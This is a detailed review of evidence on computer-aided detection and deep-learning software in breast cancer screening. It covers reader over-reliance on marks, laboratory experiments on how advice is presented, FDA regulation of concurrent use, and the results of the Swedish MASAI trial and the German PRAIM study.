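Strigini and colleagues used an example with invented rates to show what the overlap between the cancers that software and readers find difficult means for designers. In the example, nine in ten cancers are easy, and the software misses 7% of these and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong, a small difference compared with 40% and 90% for difficult cancers. Overall, readers using the software miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of the total. Perfect software would still leave it at 16.6%, because readers don't always act on a correct mark.

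The overlap limited what CAD could achieve in the British trial, but it was not the main reason for the disappointing result. Sensitivity rose by about half a point, whereas it would have risen by 10.5 points if readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and lost none of the others.

Judging by the miss rates on easier and harder cancers, two of these readers chosen at random would both have missed about 13% of the cancers or more, close to the 14.3% for a reader and the software. Yet in a study of 6,111 women in the British screening programme, a second reader raised sensitivity by 8.2% and CAD raised it by only 1.3%, according to Ridley's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*. The study probably included only a few dozen cancers, so these figures are rough. A likely reason for the difference is that a second reader can argue for recalling a woman, whereas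 a CAD mark has no effect unless the first reader accepts it.

### Is the loss among the best readers real?

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to make differences look larger than they are. The evidence of harm also comes from only six readers. Without CAD, these readers made 36 correct decisions out of 89 on the harder cancers, and a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 fewer correct decisions. The original investigators had found no evidence that CAD affected more and less able readers differently when they checked for this.

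Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. The six best readers were identified by their results without CAD, and some of their success was probably luck. They would be expected to do slightly worse on another reading, with or without software. They found 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If their whole lead had been luck, they would have fallen back by about ten points, which is most of the 14.5-point drop.

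The researchers reply that a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity without CAD, so selecting readers by skill should not have selected people who had been lucky with the cancers. This only partly answers the objection, because the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08) and the six readers did find more of the harder cancers than the others. The small gain among the other 44 readers is less open to this objection, because they make up nearly the whole group. Their sensitivity on the easier cancers was only 0.3 points below the average for all readers, so a return to the average could explain little of the 1.6-point rise.

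Alberdi and colleagues' analysis of individual lesions gives a better answer. They measured readers' skill and lesions' difficulty across all the readings, with and without CAD, so chance successes in either condition counted equally. The top 10% to 20% of readers still appeared to do worse with CAD on lesions of medium difficulty. This makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation, but the analysis used the same 50 readers, so it is not a replication.

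It also makes the cause harder to understand. It covers only lesions that the software marked correctly, so a missing mark can't explain why the best readers missed them. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may distract these readers, or that seeing so many false marks makes them less suspicious of a doubtful spot when the software marks it. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked separately at correctly marked and unmarked cancers. AuntMinnieEurope reported from a 2008 conference that, in the team's results, readers who were better at telling cancer from normal tissue were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks.

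At the same conference, someone in the audience proposed adjusting CAD's settings to each reader's skill. Alberdi and colleagues have raised the possibility that some readers should not use it. There is too little evidence for a clinic to do either. Researchers would first have to rank readers on one set of films and test the effect of CAD on another, so that luck in the first set could not produce a loss in the second. They would also need each reader to read the films twice without CAD, to find out how many decisions change anyway.

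## Does reading first and checking the marks second protect the reader's judgment?

Reading first gives some protection, but less than the directions for use imply. The marks can't influence an opinion formed before they appeared, and in a laboratory experiment with students, misplaced marks did less harm when they appeared late. But a reader who knows marks are coming may search less carefully, and may drop a doubtful finding if the software doesn't mark it. Since 2017 the FDA has allowed some products to show their output from the start, mainly on evidence that this saves time.

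The directions set the order of the steps, but not how hard the reader searches in the first one. Kunar describes a 2019 eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image in their first search when marks were to follow than when they searched without CAD. Du-Crow's team thought that the expected marks acted as a "safety net". People don't always miss more when they look at less of an image, but the effect arose before any mark was visible, when second-reader use is supposed to keep the reader independent.

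### What readers did with the marks

*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) also describes what researchers saw during about a month of watching British readers use ImageChecker, in trial conditions and in everyday screening. The researchers filmed the readers, asked them to think aloud, and discussed the difficult cases with them afterwards.

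The readers had instructions to let a mark draw their attention to a spot and then judge the spot themselves. Some also used the presence or absence of a mark to decide what a spot was, although ImageChecker was not designed to classify lesions. The reader who recalled a woman she probably wouldn't have recalled otherwise said aloud that the spot didn't look like a mass to her, but that the woman's dense breasts were difficult to read and the mark was enough to make her choose recall.

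Over time, readers formed beliefs about what the software would and wouldn't mark, which the researchers call a "biography" of the software. Readers often remarked that they had expected a particular mark, and sometimes dismissed it because they had already judged the spot benign. This weakens the idea that the first reading is independent, because a reader who predicts the marks while looking at the films is already taking the software into account.

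Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in these studies that CAD made readers less attentive. But people thinking aloud on camera are probably at their most attentive, and the team later found weak evidence in the trial's paper forms that readers searched less thoroughly with CAD.

The team also partly defended the readers. Most films had marks, so a film without any was informative, and readers who took it as reassurance were usually right. The researchers argued that telling readers to ignore missing marks may be bad advice, and that readers may be psychologically unable to follow it. They suggested teaching readers how much weight to give a missing mark, and mixing cases with software errors into the normal workload to remind readers how the software fails.

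No one seems to have published a count of how often American radiologists looked at the marks before reading the films. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018) lists failure to follow the reading protocol as a risk that "may lead to lower sensitivity". The best evidence, though indirect, that American radiologists departed from the protocol is the rise in specificity in Taplin's experiment.

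### Searching first in the laboratory

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, and her co-workers have tested the order of reading and several other ways of presenting the software's advice. None of their participants were radiologists. In the 2022 experiments, students with an average age of 19 learned to recognize a cancer and then searched 1,000 mammograms under each condition. Kunar had pasted one of four cancers onto 100 of these mammograms, all originally normal. Red boxes simulated the software's marks. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had a box around it, 20 had a box somewhere else, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box.

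Twenty students searched once with the boxes visible from the start and once with the boxes appearing only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. They missed 29% of the cancers when they saw the boxes from the start and 21% when they searched first. False alarms did not differ significantly, and Kunar concluded that searching first was better.

Searching first helped when the box was in the wrong place. When an image had a cancer but no box, the order made no significant difference, although the British readers' performance in Alberdi's 2004 experiment had fallen most on such cases. When the box was on the cancer, students missed 11% of cancers if they searched first and 6% if they saw the box from the start. Kunar suggests that people tend to stand by an answer they have already given, which would make them resist correct marks as well as wrong ones.

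Whether searching first is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right. It made readers miss five more of every 100 cancers with a correct box. Kunar's averages imply that it helped them find between 15 and 28 more of every 100 cancers without one, depending on how she weighted the different kinds of image. At those rates, searching first finds more cancers overall only if the software leaves more than about 15% to 26% of them unmarked. CAD left 10% unmarked in the practice that Batchelor described and 26% in Destounis's test, so in a clinic either method could find more cancers.

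The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because students reported only whether a cancer was present, not where. If a student missed the cancer, then saw a box around normal tissue and changed the answer to "present", the answer counted as correct. In a clinic, that would mean recalling a woman because of the wrong spot. Kunar thinks students probably trusted such boxes, because they spent only about half a second on the second answer, compared with a second and a quarter on the first. But if this were the main explanation for the benefit, students should also have raised more false alarms on normal images with a box, and they did not.

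Kunar takes her result as evidence against Du-Crow's safety net, but the experiment can't settle this because it had no condition without boxes. The students may have searched less carefully than they would have with no boxes at all, and still done better than when they saw the boxes from the start.

In another experiment, 20 students gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the boxes. They looked at the boxes on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes were always visible, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). People who have overlooked something don't know that they need help, so they may leave an optional aid switched off when it would be most useful. Boredom may also explain some of the low uptake, since about 14% of the answers came within a fifth of a second,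 which is too fast for a real search.

### Warnings, and words instead of marks

ImageChecker's manual warned readers not to let a missing mark dissuade them from following up a suspicious finding. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments on whether warnings about the software change what people do. Each had 40 untrained participants, who saw the software's boxes from the start. In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that they could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning made no measurable difference.

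The second experiment used a much stronger warning, which ended "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read an instruction to use the boxes. Participants who read the warning missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a box. They still benefited from correct boxes. The third experiment lowered the share of images with a cancer from half to a tenth, and the same warning then reduced false alarms but not misses.

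The strong warning therefore helped people resist a wrong box. In the second experiment, it made no significant difference to how well people found cancers without a box, the kind the manual warns about. Kunar and Watson compared "ignore" with "use" and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may also come from encouraging people to use the boxes. A clinic would also have no reason to buy software that it told its radiologists to ignore.

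One possible reason for over-reliance is that a bright box draws the eye involuntarily. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a line of text beside the mammogram. Their four experiments had 152 participants, again without medical expertise. The text correctly indicated cancer on 20 of the 30 images that showed it, and wrongly indicated cancer on 90 of the 270 normal images.

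Participants still relied on the advice. They raised more false alarms when the text pointed to cancer, and overall they missed more cancers when it didn't. Their reliance therefore can't be fully explained by the box drawing their attention.

The wording and frequency of the messages also mattered. Participants missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images and the others had no message. The advice swayed them more when every image had a message, including "Cancer Absent" on those the software passed, perhaps because an explicit all-clear is more reassuring than no message. Unlike the other groups, participants who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers with that message than of those without it, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They had no group without advice, so their results can rank the four formats but can't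 show whether any was better than no advice.

### Marks only on request

The Dutch study *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that shows no marks until the reader clicks on a suspicious spot. If the software has found something there, an outline appears with a score, coloured from yellow to red as the estimated chance of cancer rises. All other marks stay hidden. The researchers built it this way because they thought that readers often misjudge cancers they have seen, and that CAD should help with those judgments.

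Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms read 120 cases with and without this system. The cases included 40 cancers, all masses that the original readers had missed. The table gives the average share of cancers that readers located correctly at thresholds that would recall no more than 10% of the women without cancer.

| | Reading alone | Clicking for marks | Reader's and software's scores combined by formula |
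|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Clicking produced a statistically significant improvement for the nine readers together and added only about a second to the average reading time. But most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with the marks.

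No reader saw the combined scores in the last column. The researchers calculated them afterwards as a weighted average of the reader's and the software's scores for each spot. All four radiologists improved this way, on average by more than they did by clicking, although the difference between the two methods was not significant across the nine readers. Such a formula keeps the reader's opinion independent and gives a missing mark a fixed weight, instead of leaving each reader to decide how much it means. The researchers doubted that clinics would readily accept it.

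Marks shown only on request can't help with a cancer that the reader never notices. In this study the loss was small, because the average reader clicked on or reported all but five of the 41 correct marks. But readers clicked on an average of 305 of the 587 available marks, and one reader clicked on 500, which looks more like hunting for marks than resolving doubts. They also knew roughly how many cases were abnormal, and would probably click less in ordinary screening.

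The Dutch study did not include ordinary marks for comparison. According to Kunar, a 2013 study by Hupse and colleagues made that comparison and found marks on request more effective for detecting masses. That study also used a set with many cancers and showed readers some images more than once.

### How concurrent use became official

In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker for use after the initial reading. In March 2017 it approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for concurrent use, meaning during the initial reading. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) states that no other concurrent detection software for mammography existed at the time. PowerLook works with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of images through the breast. It picks out up to five suspicious areas in each stack and blends them into a single flat image, which the radiologist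 can use to find them in the stack.

ImageChecker's makers had promised that a second look would detect more cancers, whereas iCAD promised faster reading with no significant loss of accuracy. In iCAD's main study, 20 radiologists read 240 cases, including 61 cancers, with and without the software. Reading time fell by 29% with the software, or about 20 seconds per case. The average AUC was 0.841 without the software and 0.850 with it, and the margin of error for the difference ran from −0.012 to +0.030. To pass, iCAD only had to show that the AUC had not fallen by more than 0.05. The FDA noted that the analysis did not link speed to accuracy, so there was no penalty for reading a case quickly and getting it wrong.

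The study compared using the software concurrently with reading without it. The results support the claim that radiologists can read faster without losing much accuracy, but the study did not compare the safety of concurrent and second-reader use.

The FDA recognized that users "may rely too heavily on the absence of CAD findings" and so miss cancers. It considered this risk mitigated because the software is an aid and the radiologist always makes the final decision. That is a weak safeguard, because readers also made the final decision in the British and American experiments with unmarked cancers.

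iCAD's results include one small test of this risk. PowerLook could not detect calcifications, and 13 of the cancers appeared only as calcifications. Radiologists found 88.1% of these without the software and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two decisions in 260. The product's label warns of this gap, and radiologists who know about it have no reason to find the software's silence about calcifications reassuring. Readers may cope better with a known gap than with failures they can't predict, though 13 cancers are too few to be sure.

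In December 2018 the FDA cleared a second version, also for concurrent use. Innolitics' *PowerLook Tomo Detection V2 Software* describes a deep-learning program that also finds calcifications and scores each finding and each case from 0 to 100%. According to Innolitics, its intended use covers diagnosis as well as detection. The British readers had gone against instructions when they used the software to judge what a lesion was, but that use was now part of a product's stated purpose.

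After these decisions, the FDA moved mammography software that only detects suspicious areas, such as ImageChecker, from class III to class II, in an order that took effect on 21 February 2020. Class III is the FDA's most strictly regulated class of device, and new products in it need full premarket approval. Class II has a faster and less burdensome route to market. The second version of PowerLook, which also covers diagnosis, already came under a separate rule. In its 2018 proposal for the change, the FDA cited its experience since 1998 with 11 approved products. It had received no reports of problems with these devices in the previous ten years, and the only recall in that time was of a product sold without approval.

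The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) says that software showing marks during the reader's normal review would "likely" come under the new rules. The order requires makers to show that their product improves readers' performance when they follow the instructions, and to describe the intended reading protocol on the label. One commenter asked the agency to require periodic retraining of clinicians and data from clinical use. The FDA refused both, saying that nearly 20 years of experience had not shown that such studies were necessary and that labelling would deal with misuse.

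The lack of reports is weak evidence that readers were using the software safely. CAD can leave a cancer unmarked without malfunctioning, and a radiologist who then misses that cancer has little reason to blame the software. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare the marks with later diagnoses, which requires the kind of clinical data the commenter had asked for.

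## How do deep-learning readers differ, and have they improved screening?

Deep-learning readers can raise far fewer false alarms than CAD did, and European screening programmes that use them have found more cancers with less work for radiologists. Most of this evidence comes from programmes in which two people normally read each mammogram. American clinics mostly used CAD to support a single reader, and a large randomised trial of deep-learning software used that way began only in October 2025.

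### What changed in the software

CAD's developers largely decided in advance what the program should look for, such as clusters of bright specks with certain shapes. A deep-learning reader learns what to look for from mammograms of women whose diagnoses the developers already know. The program scores an image, compares the score with the diagnosis, and slightly adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many repetitions, it responds to the patterns that best separate cancers from normal tissue, including some that no radiologist has described.

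*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara built its product, Vara MG. The developers used more than two million images, which they labelled normal, benign or malignant from radiologists' reports and biopsy results. They confirmed the normal labels by checking the women's later screens. Radiologists also outlined findings on more than 200,000 of the images so that the program could learn to locate cancers as well as detect them.

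The finished software scores each image and combines the scores into a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole examination. It can also use earlier mammograms, which ImageChecker could not, though this may matter less than expected. Michael Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which another product had an AUC of 0.93, and adding earlier images made no significant difference.

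The score for the whole examination is the more important change. CAD produced marks, which a clinic could do little with except show to a reader. With a score, a clinic can rank its examinations by suspicion and treat the most suspicious differently from the least. Vara MG uses one model, tuned to miss few cancers, to tag about 60% of examinations as normal. A second model, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The reader sees neither a tag nor an alert for the rest.

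### How well the software reads alone

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested a commercial deep-learning reader on 26,693 digital mammograms taken in the United States between 2010 and 2019 (Imaging Technology News, *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates*, 2025). The software sorted the mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk, and the researchers compared these categories with the original radiologists' decisions. They used a state cancer registry to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

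| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 93.3% | 7.2% |
| Software, elevated risk only | 74.4% | 86.3% | 14.0% |
| Software, intermediate or elevated risk | 94.0% | about 58% | 41.8% |

(The 58% is calculated from the recall rate.) At the stricter threshold, the software would have recalled twice as many women as the radiologists and found fewer cancers. At the looser threshold, it would have found more cancers than the radiologists, but only by recalling two women in five. On the simple bell-curve model, both thresholds correspond to an AUC of about 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the radiologists. The team also tested 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations and saw a similar pattern.

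This comparison favours the radiologists, however. If the software flags a small cancer that the radiologist misses, and the woman develops no symptoms within the year, nobody diagnoses the cancer and the study counts the flag as a false alarm. If the radiologist flags a cancer that the software misses, doctors usually confirm it within weeks, and the study counts it as a miss for the software. The true gap is therefore smaller than the one in the table, but nobody can measure it without following up the women whom only the software flagged.

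In other studies, the software outperformed radiologists. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one review found a pooled AUC of 0.87 for software and 0.81 for human readers on digital mammograms. Those figures come from experiments with test sets. When researchers compared the software with decisions that radiologists had made in ordinary screening, the two performed about equally well. The results from ordinary screening deserve more weight, because CAD also looked better in the studies behind its approval than in clinics.

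The UCLA team emphasised that the software was reliable when it classed a mammogram as negative. At the stricter threshold, 99.8% of the women it cleared were free of cancer, compared with 99.9% of those the radiologists cleared. Both percentages were bound to be high, because about 99.5% of all the women were free of cancer. The software missed about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women it cleared, and the radiologists missed about 0.7 per 1,000 women they cleared.

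### Fewer false alarms

Human readers dismissed nearly all of CAD's marks because nearly all of them were false. A deep-learning reader can be much more selective, depending on its threshold. The products in this table were used on different groups of women, so small differences between their results mean little.

| | Examinations flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| CAD in Schwartz's Texas study, any mark | 780 |
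| Software in the UCLA study, intermediate or elevated risk | 418 |
| Software in the UCLA study, elevated risk | 140 |
| Vara MG, score high enough for an alert | 15 |
| Vara MG, alert shown to a reader | 9 |

In the tests by Destounis and by Cole, CAD marked about three quarters of cancers, roughly the share that the newer UCLA software caught at its stricter threshold. But CAD marked 78% of examinations in Texas, whereas the UCLA software flagged 14%. This is a technical advance, although more than 40% of women would still be flagged if readers also had to consider every intermediate score.

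The last two rows differ because of how Vara MG presents its alerts. The radiologist reads the examination first. The software then shows an alert, with the suspicious region outlined, only if the radiologist calls the examination normal and the software's score is very high. CAD, by contrast, displayed all its marks, including those on cancers the reader had already found.

In the German screening that Eisemann and colleagues studied, Vara MG showed these alerts on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted the alert on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 was therefore on a cancer that the reader had just passed over, compared with at best one CAD mark in 2,000. The alerts led to fewer than three recalls for each cancer, compared with 19 in Freer and Ulissey's study. Readers may take an alert more seriously when it appears on fewer than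 one examination in a hundred and is often right.

Nobody can yet calculate how often readers accepted a correct alert, the share *a* in the formula for sensitivity with CAD. Readers rejected more than half of the alerts, and the number of cancers among the women whose alerts were rejected is unknown. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at this group after two to three years of follow-up.

### The jobs clinics give to the software

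Clinics now use deep-learning readers in three main ways. One is to give a human reader marks or scores, as CAD did. The human still makes every decision, so the software can help only if they accept its advice.

The software can also be used to decide how many people read a case, which is usually called triage. Two radiologists read the high-scoring examinations and one reads the rest. A more radical proposal would leave low-scoring examinations to the software alone. By the Norwegian study's calculation, if radiologists read only the examinations that the software rated high-risk, human reading could fall by about 70%, but the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. With either approach, a low score removes a reader who might have disagreed, rather than just influencing a reader's opinion.

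Some programmes have also tested the software as a replacement for the second reader. Its result counts as a separate reading, and if it differs from the radiologist's, other radiologists decide the case. This removes one of CAD's main weaknesses, because a radiologist who missed a cancer can no longer dismiss the software's finding without review by others.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, the radiologists did not see the software's results when they read. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that one radiologist and the software together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of error from 0% to 9%, and that the software alone found 2% fewer, with a margin from 7% fewer to 4% more. Eisemann and colleagues report that recalls fell by 4% when the software replaced one reader. The result for the software alone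 was more favourable than in the UCLA study, but in Sweden the radiologists could follow up women whom only the software had flagged, so cancers found in those women counted in its favour.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The strongest evidence for deep-learning readers comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

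In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At that rate, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44% recorded in the trial.

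| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Detection rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%. False alarms did not increase significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group. In each group, 1.5% of the women had a false alarm.

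The main question was whether screening with fewer human readers would miss more cancers, which would later appear as interval cancers. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning the trial would succeed if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. MASAI therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that the software reduces interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, and chance alone often produces a difference of 11 between counts of that size.

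Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also emphasises that the AI group had fewer dangerous interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted 75 invasive interval cancers with AI and 89 without, and 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes with AI and 59 without. They present these counts descriptively, not as statistical tests. The pattern is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

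### What the extra cancers were

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it is closely connected to the result for interval cancers. MASAI calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of about 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

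If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding cancers that did not show up in the other group during the two years of follow-up. Because assignment was random, the other group presumably had a similar number of these cancers, still undiagnosed.

Some of the additional cancers may be dangerous ones found early, and others might never have caused harm, as in Feig and Fenton's disagreement about CAD. Lund University describes the additional cancers as mostly small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding. If the AI group's detection rate fell at the next screening round, that would be good evidence that the software had found cancers earlier. If the next round found as many cancers as usual, overdiagnosis would be more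 likely.

### Why MASAI can't say which change helped

In the AI group, the software determined who read each examination, and radiologists saw its marks and knew its score. The trial compared this combination with double reading, so its results do not show how much each part contributed.

Triage's contribution is the most puzzling, because no woman in the AI group had more readers than she would have had with double reading, and most had one fewer. If triage helped, it must have changed how radiologists worked. With less to read, they may have had more time for difficult cases. Triage also puts most of the cancers in a small group of examinations. If nine in ten of the cancers found at screening were among the tenth of examinations that scored 10, about 6% of the women in that group would have had one, compared with well under 1% of all women. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists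 missed fewer cancers when cancers were more common, so readers may have done better on these examinations even without marks.

Knowing the score could have had a similar effect. A radiologist may be more inclined to recall a woman for a faint shadow if her examination scored 10 than if it scored 2. If readers shifted their recalls in this way from low scores to high ones, they would find more cancers without raising more false alarms overall, which fits the unchanged specificity. They would also depend more on the software and be more likely to miss a cancer that it had scored low.

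The marks may have helped readers find lesions they had overlooked, as CAD's developers once hoped. To separate these effects, researchers would need more groups in which readers saw marks without scores, or in which the software assigned the readers but showed them nothing. ScreenTrustCAD hid the software's output from readers and found only 4% more cancers, so much of MASAI's gain may have come from what readers saw. But the comparison is weak because the two studies used the software for different jobs.

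An American practice that adopted only part of the system, for example by buying the same software and showing its marks to a single radiologist, would have no grounds to expect to detect 29% more cancers.

### The German study in ordinary practice

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. It covered 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use Vara MG or their usual software. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara MG.

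After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a rise of 17.6% (margin of error 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the AI group had a larger share of easy, normal examinations. Radiologists could see in their case lists which examinations the software had tagged as normal. Some read those with Vara MG and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because early versions of Vara MG could not enlarge all four images together. The researchers learned of this habit during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They gave most weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the software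 had tagged them as normal.

Before adjustment, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recalled 44.5 and 38.4 women per 1,000. The adjustment more than doubled the relative gain in detection and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The surplus of normal examinations in the AI group can't explain that group's higher recall rate, since the surplus should have lowered the rate. Most of the change must come from differences between radiologists, with those who recalled more women also using Vara MG more often.

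Eisemann and colleagues tried several other methods of adjustment and got similar results. They also ran a check in which the software should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8%. Their estimate is probably roughly right but, unlike MASAI's, it relies on a statistical correction.

Detection of in-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, accounting for more than half of the extra detection. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues had likewise found that only in-situ detection rose with CAD. Oddly, the highest-grade invasive cancers, which tend to grow fastest, were significantly less common in the AI group, at 0.6 per 1,000 compared with 0.8. Software can't prevent these cancers, so either radiologists missed some of them, the groups still differed after adjustment, or the difference was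 a chance finding among the many results the researchers calculated.

### Gains and losses in the German figures

PRAIM's counts allow a rough comparison between the cancers readers found because of the software and those they missed because of it, which was not possible in studies of CAD in routine practice. The alerts show how many were found, and the normal tags give some indication of how many were missed.

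Readers accepted alerts on 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all of them. That may slightly overstate the benefit, because each woman had two readers, and the other reader could have flagged some of the same cancers. Still, 204 cancers among 260,739 women is about 0.8 per 1,000, which is most of the estimated gain of one per 1,000.

Unlike the alert, the normal tag appears before the radiologist reads the examination, so it can affect how carefully they look. Radiologists using Vara MG spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues accept that the tag "may exploit automation bias" and suggest that this could reduce false recalls. The same bias could also cause radiologists to miss cancers.

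Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000), where they read without Vara MG. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16 cancers. The difference is of borderline statistical significance and isn't adjusted for which radiologists read the examinations. It also excludes any cancers that readers missed because the software showed neither a tag nor an alert.

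Even so, a loss of 16 is small compared with a gain of up to 204. A rough calculation from Taplin's experiment suggested that CAD's gains and losses could cancel out. Vara MG seems to have done better because its alerts were right often enough for readers to act on them, and because the examinations it tagged as normal contained very few detectable cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and there would have been 57% fewer examinations to read. The calculation covers only cancers that screening found. If interval cancers later appear among women whose examinations were tagged normal, the case for leaving those examinations unread will be weaker.

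### Comparing like with like

Several other studies have found similar results to MASAI and PRAIM. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 after a programme introduced AI-assisted reading, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Like Gur's study of CAD, this one compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed. In Britain, the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports that the GEMINI study found software could raise detection by 10.4% and cut workload by more than 30%.

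Pooling such results makes little sense. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines three prospective studies and gets a 13% rise in detection, with a margin of error from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. It advises against using the figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The same problem affects any comparison between CAD and deep-learning readers, so it is better to match studies by what they compared.

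| Comparison | CAD | Deep-learning readers |
|---|---|---|
| One reader with software against one reader alone | Fenton and Lehman found no clear gain in routine practice | AI-STREAM in Korea found 13.8% more cancers |
| Mostly one reader with software against two readers | CADET II found 198 and 199 of 227 cancers | MASAI found 29% more cancers |
| Two readers, with or without software | No large study | PRAIM found 17.6% more cancers |

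The second row is the fairest evidence of progress, because both entries are randomised trials in European programmes. In CADET II, one reader with CAD roughly equalled two readers, while the MASAI system clearly beat two readers. However, MASAI's radiologists still read the most suspicious tenth of examinations twice, which CADET II's single readers did not, so part of the advantage may come from better organisation rather than better software.

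The first row matters most for American clinics, and its evidence for deep learning is thin. AI-STREAM took place in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. This paired study compared readings of the same women's mammograms with and without software. Freer and Ulissey's study of CAD also compared decisions about the same films, but larger studies of routine practice did not confirm the gain it found. The Korean result is more believable because there were fewer false alarms, but the paired design also leaves open whether radiologists read differently once they always have help.

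In MASAI, Swedish readers without AI recalled only about 2% of women, whereas the American radiologists in the UCLA study recalled 7.2%. As with the English readers in CADET II, such a low recall rate may leave more cancers for software to find. The two groups' sensitivities, 73.8% and 88.6%, are not comparable, because MASAI counted missed cancers over two years and the UCLA study over one.

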